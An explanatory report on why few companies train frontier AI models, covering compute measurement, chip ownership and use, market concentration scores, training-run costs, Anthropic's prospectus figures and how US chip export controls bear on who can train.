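# Why So Few Companies Train Frontier AI, and How Export Controls Could Change That

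## What is a frontier training run, and what do chip export controls restrict?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To train one, a company runs a program that works through an enormous body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This takes so much computing power, or compute, that only a handful of companies attempt it, and they all rely on specialised chips. Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designs them. The US government restricts which foreign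 companies may buy these chips, so a company's ability to train a frontier model can depend on licences as well as money.

### How a large model is made

The first large stage is pretraining. Developers gather and clean text, code and images, mostly from the internet. The model then learns to predict the next small piece of each text, called a token. After each batch, the training program measures how far off the predictions were and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), an essay on how regulation should treat newer training methods, says leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens at the start of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as particularly sensitive to policies that affect access to compute or data.

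No single chip could do this work in a useful time, so developers divide each batch among thousands of chips. The chips have to pool their results before the next batch can start, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Pretraining therefore needs one large cluster with very fast links, or a few clusters that work closely together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated the growth of the largest clusters and projected that the leading one would have 2 million chips and draw 9 gigawatts by June 2030, a scale beyond any existing industrial facility. Companies may increasingly spread a run over several locations to avoid building at that scale on one site.

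A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers usually fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grading program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts. Separate groups of chips can do that while exchanging updated weights only occasionally, so reinforcement learning at the frontier may occupy thousands of chips but require less communication between them than pretraining does.

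Developers do most of their work before the run that produces the released model. They test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Three companies are a small sample, and the MiniMax figure drops to about 12% without its video models. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run's share of the computation is probably somewhat higher than its share of the spending. Many experiments need far fewer chips than the final run, but a developer with many ideas to test has to run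 many experiments at once, each on its own group of chips. Research compute means all the chips used for this work, including both experiments and training.

Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. One copy of a model needs only a small group of chips; Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, for instance, models inference on racks of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Inference becomes expensive when many people use the model. OpenAI, with around a billion users, divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Copies of a model do not have to work in step with one another, so a company with many small, scattered clusters could serve a large model to customers and still find it very hard to pretrain one.

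### Counting operations and counting chips

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations, and a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. The two are often confused because their abbreviations are similar, but the total is an amount of work, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP/s is a rate, like the car's speed.

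Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's, measuring both in 8-bit arithmetic, a type of low-precision arithmetic now common in AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

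A small calculation links chips and days to total operations. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. In 16-bit arithmetic each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Assume they reach 25% of the peak, the middle of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu use for pretraining. Then:

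10,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.25 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates the same figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The same cluster would perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations at 15% utilisation and about 3.0 × 10^25 at 35%. A run of 10^26 operations in the same 100 days would need about 47,000 chips at 25% utilisation. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut that number by up to half.

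H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, and this limitation matters particularly for export controls. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese buyers to comply with an earlier version of the US rules. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips, so Denain and Wu assumed a lower utilisation for it than Epoch AI's default. Ten thousand H800s count as 10,000 H100-equivalents but will probably complete less training than 10,000 H100s. H100-equivalents can also understate the performance of newer hardware. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a 4.6-fold rise in a year in the capacity to run AI agents by that measure, compared with 2.6-fold for compute alone.

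### Owning chips, renting them and using a finished model

A company can train AI on rented chips. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and owned very little of that hardware. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips, but they share those chips with advertising, search and, at Google, outside cloud customers. The largest owners of data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers.

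Figures for chip ownership and chip use can therefore differ. When a laboratory rents chips, Epoch AI's ownership data attribute them to the cloud company. The data for China include chips that Chinese companies bought, but not those they rent from data centres abroad. Using distant chips over a network is called remote access. It can fully substitute for ownership if the provider has a large enough cluster and will commit it to the customer for months.

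A business that builds a product on a finished model such as Claude or GPT sends requests to the developer or a cloud company and pays for the answers. It needs no AI chips of its own and never receives the model's weights. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on owned or rented chips, and train it further. This further training usually takes much less compute than the original run. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission expects most modifications to stay below that level, according to its *General FAQ*.

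### Two ways to define a frontier developer

Lawmakers have mostly used a fixed amount of training compute to define which models count as frontier. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. A provider above that threshold may argue that its model falls short, and the European Commission may designate a model below it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a state law on transparency in frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer under the law, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

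A fixed threshold lets a company work out before training whether the law will apply to it. But because training runs keep growing, even companies far behind the leader can eventually cross it. Suppose a leading company's largest run uses 10^26 operations, a follower's uses 4 × 10^24, a twenty-fifth as much, and both quadruple every year. That rate is at the low end of the four- to fivefold annual growth that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites for the past decade. The follower passes the EU threshold after one year and California's after three, when its largest run uses 2.6 × 10^26 operations. By then the leader has reached 6.4 × 10^27, so the follower's run is still a twenty-fifth the size. A relative test, such as "within a factor of ten of the largest run", would have excluded the follower throughout.

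Real models show the same divergence. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations, from twelve developers that included Mistral, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. The largest with an estimate was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26. Only five of the twelve (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had a model within a factor of ten of that figure. The count of five is uncertain because estimates inferred from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Z.ai's best model fell just outside the range.

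Kumar and Manning projected both kinds of count. They extrapolated the total compute available for AI, assigned part of it to training released models, and divided that part among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 operations, up from about 30 in April 2025, and 81 above 10^26, up from two. The number of models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run stayed at 14 to 16, though the range was wide, from 6 to 35. These forecasts count models, and one company may release several.

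The relative count may not hold steady, because it depends on the largest run's share of total compute. If the largest run uses half of all the compute used to train released models in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale; if it uses 5%, at most twenty can. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to join the leaders and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. On Epoch AI's list a few months later, xAI led and the other two were more than a factor of ten behind.

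Both laws allow for revision. The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

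Differences in training compute also don't exactly match differences in ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably took more. Caputo also objected to thresholds in general because a count of training operations leaves out the extra computation that "reasoning" models do while answering, which adds to their ability.

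For questions about competition, the finished model's capability is the better measure. In this report, a frontier developer is a company whose latest model matches or comes close to the best public models. Models date quickly, so six months is a reasonable window for comparison, and a company must train and release a model within that window for it to count as current. A competitive training run is one large enough to produce a model near the best of its window.

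### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, technology or services to certain foreign buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. A seller applies with details of the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS also has authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, which is partly why it can block the sale of a chip made in Taiwan.

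Controls on chips limit what a foreign company can own, and controls on chipmaking machines limit its country's ability to produce substitutes. The most complex of these machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and several US allies restrict them too. Remote access is harder to cover with export controls, because the chip stays in its data centre and the customer receives only a service. A rule on shipping chips does not by itself stop a foreign company from renting them, so a government that wants to prevent this has to regulate the rental. Governments can also restrict the export of model weights, the files that let whoever obtains them run a model without having trained it. Caputo describes a US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, that would have barred the export to US adversaries of closed weights, which developers keep private.

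## How concentrated is frontier training?

Frontier training can look highly concentrated or fairly open, depending on what analysts count. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. But Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied a standard antitrust measure to the companies that release large AI models and found a score of about 490 out of 10,000, roughly what twenty companies of equal size would score.

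The table compares the main measures. Epoch AI estimated the chip figures, Akimitsu calculated the scores on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), an antitrust measure, and Kumar and Manning made the forecast. The count of companies is based on a cut-off in Epoch AI's model capability scores.

| Measure | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI chips | Five hyperscalers have 71% | End of 2025 |
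| Use of AI chips | Five developers have roughly 38% | End of 2025 |
| Location of AI chips | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China | Since 2022 |
| Cloud revenue | HHI of 1,410 | 2025 |
| Number of models released | HHI of about 490 | 2025 |
| Requests to models on one platform | HHI of about 1,150 | July 2026 |
| Companies with a model near the top score | Four | First half of 2026 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 (forecast) | 2026 |

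### Who owns the chips

Few companies disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI uses chip sellers' revenue to estimate how many chips they have sold, then divides those chips among buyers. For Nvidia, it starts with the company's statements to investors that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It uses estimates by Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia to help split that half between individual companies, and compares the results with each company's capital spending. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, because a constant share would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom. It counts chips that Google and Amazon design themselves as belonging to those companies.

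On this basis, the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The chip data has some sizeable gaps. Epoch AI groups the buyers of a significant minority of the chips as "Other", without a full breakdown. The figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI also counts most chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

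The 71% is also nearly a year old. Epoch AI left out early 2026 because the data were not final, and a lot of hardware has arrived since. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Google may not keep all the new chips, because Anthropic planned to start buying large numbers of them outright.

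Even perfect data on chip ownership would mostly show which companies rent chips out, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own many chips, but none of them has a model close to the best.

### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of the compute used for research, training and inference at the five developers with the most compute, as of December 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

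| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Estimated share of Meta's chips, plus rentals |
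| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity of its data centres |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million by then, but some had not been installed yet. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the five developers used about 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share rises to about half, although a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably had less than half.

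The estimates vary a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia sold at the time. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives 1.64 million chips, very close to the first estimate. Anthropic's figure depends on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor with reasons to look bigger, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

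The uncertainty about DeepMind's compute is mostly about how Google divides its chips. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use about 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind uses about 57% of the other half. This gives DeepMind 46% of Google's chips in operation, or 1.58 million out of 3.42 million. Its share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, so DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI.

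The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what they include. Anthropic's estimate includes the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude for their own customers, while OpenAI's probably excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run GPT models. Adding that compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

Chip ownership and chip use give different impressions of how concentrated frontier training is, largely because Google and Meta use so many of their chips for other work. Smaller developers, open-weight models and AI for video or biology account for another part of the remaining compute. A newcomer can't easily assemble these chips for a frontier run, because they are already in use and spread across many data centres.

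Compute use is probably becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was quadrupling each year while the world total tripled, and Epoch AI thought Anthropic's was growing faster still. If two companies start with 20% and grow at OpenAI's pace, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and doubts that the industry can expand fast enough to sustain such growth for long. Some consolidation has already happened. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

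Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only US developers so far. The available figures for China cover the country as a whole rather than individual developers.

### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% in other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures include the chips that China makes itself.

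China's share is 15% by one older measure and 5% by another. The higher figure comes from a list of large clusters. Epoch AI reported that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance on that list as of May 2025. But the list, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so a few missing clusters could change a country's share considerably. The customs data should be more complete.

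The lower figure describes ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers. This excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Just over 5% of the 20 million is a little more than a million, so adding the median smuggling estimate would raise China's share to around 8%, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 13%.

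### Scoring concentration with the HHI

To calculate the HHI, take each company's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares. Suppose four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. If the top two in the example merged, the score would rise to 5,400. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it, which is 3.3 for the example before the merger. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

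Akimitsu calculated concentration scores for each layer of the AI supply chain, using data up to July 2026. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the top three providers receive 63% of revenue. That revenue includes ordinary business computing as well as AI, so it is only a rough guide to who controls AI chips. A similar calculation for AI chip ownership gives a score of at least 1,150, because Google's 25% share contributes 625 points and the other four hyperscalers' combined 46% contributes at least 529.

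The score of about 490 for developers is based on how many models each one released. Each release counts equally, so a company that publishes ten modest models counts for ten times as much as one that publishes a single enormous model. Akimitsu's data also include 164 "frontier" models for 2025, far more than the number that competed with the best. Both factors make the top of the market look much less concentrated than it is.

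Measuring concentration by training compute can give a very different result. In 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25 operations, or 37% of the 1.35 × 10^26 used by all the released models in Kumar and Manning's data. That share alone adds about 1,370 points to the concentration score, while Akimitsu's score for developers stayed near 500 throughout the period. The gap isn't always so large, since the biggest model of 2024 used only about a tenth of that year's total, which would add about 100 points.

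Akimitsu also measured use, with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. The score there was 1,149 in July 2026. The largest developer had 19% of the traffic, and Chinese developers together had about 66%. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and are probably more sensitive to price than most users, and the data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT directly.

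By country, the model score rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations released 68. That gives a score of about 4,000, still far above the threshold for high concentration.

Akimitsu mainly argues that the worst concentration is further up the supply chain, where competition authorities pay less attention. Three companies make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, for a score of 4,174. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors (8,100), and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines (10,000). A US antitrust agency can do little about a foreign supplier with no rivals, so Akimitsu expects governments to rely on export controls and industrial policy instead. The evidence on these suppliers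 is strong, but the claim that models are the least concentrated layer is weaker because it relies on measures that barely reflect how few companies are at the top.

### Who has a model near the best

Counting frontier developers requires a measure of capability and a cut-off. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Seven points is therefore roughly half a year of progress, a reasonable cut-off for "near the best".

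OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest Epoch AI score, 161.3, among models released from January to June 2026. Anthropic (161.0), Google (155.1) and Meta (154.6) came within seven points of it. All four developers are American. The Chinese developers Alibaba (153.2), Z.ai (152.7) and Moonshot (151.4) missed the seven-point cut-off by one to three points, and DeepSeek (149.7) and xAI (148.9) missed it by about five. Epoch AI puts the average gap for the best open-weight models in 2026 at 8 points, which is also just outside the cut-off.

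A stricter test would require a new model to match the best score from the end of 2025, 154.7, and Meta would miss that by a fraction of a point. With a cut-off of ten points instead of seven, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot would qualify, bringing the count to seven companies. The scores are also uncertain. Meta's 90% range is 151 to 162 and Alibaba's is 151 to 160, so there is little basis for treating Meta as inside the frontier and Alibaba as clearly outside it.

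The four developers released twelve models above the cut-off in those six months: five from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, two from Google and one from Meta. Their HHI by number of releases is about 3,190, roughly what three companies with equal numbers of releases would score. Some of the twelve are variants of each other, but leaving out OpenAI's two "Pro" versions only lowers the score to 3,000. Limiting Akimitsu's method to models near the top produces a score more than six times as high.

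Leading scores have since risen quickly. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. The seven-point cut-off has risen to 167, and both companies clear it.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic and OpenAI 53 points each on its own index in September, Meta 48, Alibaba 40 and DeepSeek 36. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place in October, and Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore clearly belong to the latest six-month group. Meta is borderline because it was five points behind Anthropic and OpenAI in September, and all three leaders have released stronger models since.

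Ranking companies by human preference gives a slightly different list. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a model with a 25-point lead should win about 54% of its comparisons with the lower-rated model. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, which means voters should still prefer its answer almost 40% of the time. Many everyday questions don't reveal much difference between strong models, so Arena tends to show smaller gaps than tests of difficult coding or science do.

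### How the count compares with the 2025 forecast

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2026 alone was 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest run (90% range 6 to 29) and seven within a factor of about three. When they applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual counts all fell within its ranges, but some were far from the median. In 2021, for example, there were 19 models within a factor of ten, compared with a median of nine.

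Fifteen models in a year could still come from only four companies. Nobody can yet check the forecast properly, because public data on the training compute of leading closed models have been sparse since early 2025.

A count based on training compute would also include different companies. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations. It estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released nine months later, took 9.7 × 10^24, about a fiftieth as much. Yet V4 Pro scored nearly three points higher on the ECI. The factor-of-ten test would include xAI and exclude DeepSeek, although the two companies' best models in the first half of 2026 were less than a point apart.

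## Why can so few firms pay for a competitive run in any six-month window?

Renting the chips for one very large training run in early 2026 cost roughly $3 billion. The experiments behind such a run probably cost several times as much. A company that started a year later would have needed about three times the money to reach the same position. Even a company with enough money might have had to wait, because new clusters can take a year or more to arrive and the leading developers have booked capacity into the 2030s.

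### The rental bill for one run

A developer's rental bill is the number of chips multiplied by the hours it uses them and the price per chip-hour. The number of chip-hours depends on the size of the run and on how fast the chips work in practice:

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

Cloud companies rarely publish what their largest customers pay, but Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI allow a rough estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its stock of chips grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If the stock grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. That would provide 7.9 billion chip-hours, so OpenAI paid about $2 for each. Rental prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests a price of around $2.60.

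The size of the run is less certain. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, was 5 × 10^26 operations, and twice that, 10^27, is a plausible size for a large run six months later. Using the H100's 16-bit speed and 25% utilisation, as in the GPT-4 example:

10^27 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 1.12 billion chip-hours

1.12 billion chip-hours × $2.60 ≈ $2.9 billion

To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 468,000 H100-equivalents working together, more than one and a half times the capacity of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The run would cost $4.9 billion at 15% utilisation and $2.1 billion at 35%, and training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut any of these costs by up to half. A range of $1 billion to $5 billion therefore reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure.

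### Research compute and the cost of a cluster

The $2.9 billion covers only the final run. If a developer does one such run a year, and final runs take 10–20% of its research compute, roughly the range Denain and Wu estimated, the whole research programme costs $15–29 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If research and development takes half of that, as it did in 2025, it will cost $25 billion, which is within this range.

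Building a cluster costs far more than renting one for a few months. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the debt behind one of Anthropic's projects: $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs), and $15.2 billion for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Chips and buildings together therefore cost about $45 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025, so the 468,000 in the example would take about half a gigawatt and cost around $23 billion. The cost would be lower with newer chips, which do more work per watt, and higher if the loans don't cover the full cost of the buildings.

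The 100-day rental costs about an eighth as much as building the cluster. An owner can offer that price only if other customers rent the chips for the rest of the hardware's useful life. A developer could in principle rent an existing cluster for only 100 days if one were available. But owners have little reason to build a new cluster without a customer who will commit for years, so a company that needs one usually has to agree to pay much more than the cost of its run.

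### Why the amount needed keeps rising

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. If other leaders grow at the same rate and put a constant share of their compute into final runs, the size of a competitive run would double every six months. Its cost would rise more slowly, about threefold a year (4 ÷ 1.3), because AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. This is consistent with OpenAI's plan to spend about three times as much in 2026 as it did in 2025.

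The table extends the example at those rates. The figures are arithmetic rather than a forecast.

| Months after the first run | Operations needed to keep pace | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^27 | $2.9 billion |
| 6 | 2 × 10^27 | $5.1 billion |
| 12 | 4 × 10^27 | $8.8 billion |
| 18 | 8 × 10^27 | $15 billion |
| 24 | 1.6 × 10^28 | $26 billion |

A company that raises $2.9 billion and needs 18 months to find staff and chips can pay for only about a fifth of a competitive run by the time it is ready to train. Training for longer on fewer chips doesn't help either. With 100,000 chips instead of 468,000, the original run would take 468 days, and competitive runs would be nearly six times as large by the time it finished. Staying at the frontier is also much more expensive than reaching it once. A developer that completed all five runs in the table would pay about $58 billion, nearly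 half of it for the last run.

Costs were already rising quickly before the current boom. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, which found that the cost of leading models grew by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, or 41% to 87% every six months. The latest company figures are near the top of that range or above it. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's compute spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

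Those company totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are weaker evidence about training runs than Cottier and colleagues' trend. A developer with many new users could quadruple its spending without training a larger model. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders use most of the world's AI compute, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If costs only doubled each year, a company 18 months late would need 2.8 times the original sum instead of five times, and many more companies could afford to be late.

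### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

The most detailed public accounts of a frontier developer come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November. The interim figures for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
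|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.71 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 | −$0.6 billion |

The first-quarter row is the half-year totals minus the second quarter. Those totals include $8.945 billion of compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic used to spend much more on compute relative to its revenue. In early 2025 it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

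Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on developing models. Serving customers took less than a third of its first-half compute bill, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts that cost at $2.4 billion, which leaves about $6.5 billion for research, training and anything else.

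Anthropic's spending provides a check on the worked example. If final runs took 10–20% of the $6.5 billion, Anthropic spent $0.65–1.3 billion on them in six months. At the example's prices and utilisation, that buys between 2 × 10^26 and 4.5 × 10^26 operations, or up to twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. Yet Anthropic's best model in that half-year scored within a point of the highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So either its final runs took an unusually large share of the budget, or a company could match the best models of early 2026 with a final run costing less than $2.9 billion. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Even then, a company would still have to spend several billion dollars on research every six months.

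Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it spends now. By 10 November it had signed about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

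Anthropic's scheduled payments average about $106 billion a year to the end of 2030, compared with third-quarter revenue of $68 billion at an annual rate. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of payments at the first year's level. After that, it would need revenue growth or new investors. It told investors that to meet its commitments it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

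### What other developers spend

A company's spending can double in a few months, so comparing developers over different periods can be misleading. The table matches the periods as closely as the figures allow.

| Period | What it covers | Anthropic | Other developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Research compute | About $1.3 billion | Z.ai, $183 million |
| First nine months of 2025 | Research compute | Up to about $3.1 billion | MiniMax, $142 million |
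| All of 2025 | All compute | $6.8 billion | OpenAI, $16 billion |
| All of 2026 | All compute | About $29 billion | OpenAI, $50 billion planned |

The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from their listing documents, which Epoch AI used to compare the companies' expenses. Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2025 is inferred from later growth rates. Its compute bill was about $0.9 billion in the first quarter of that year and $1.4 billion in the second, and about $1 billion of that went to serving customers. The remaining $1.3 billion or so is roughly seven times what Z.ai spent on research compute in the same six months.

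The comparison with MiniMax is rougher. Epoch AI relied on press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Three-quarters of that is $3.1 billion, or 22 times MiniMax's spending. But Anthropic's spending grew during the year, so the true ratio for the first nine months was probably lower.

By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research compute had grown about fivefold, to the $6.5 billion estimated above. Z.ai would have had to increase its spending fivefold just to stay at a seventh of Anthropic's level. Z.ai's best model still only narrowly missed the frontier cut-off in that half-year, so the gap in capability was clearly smaller than the gap in spending.

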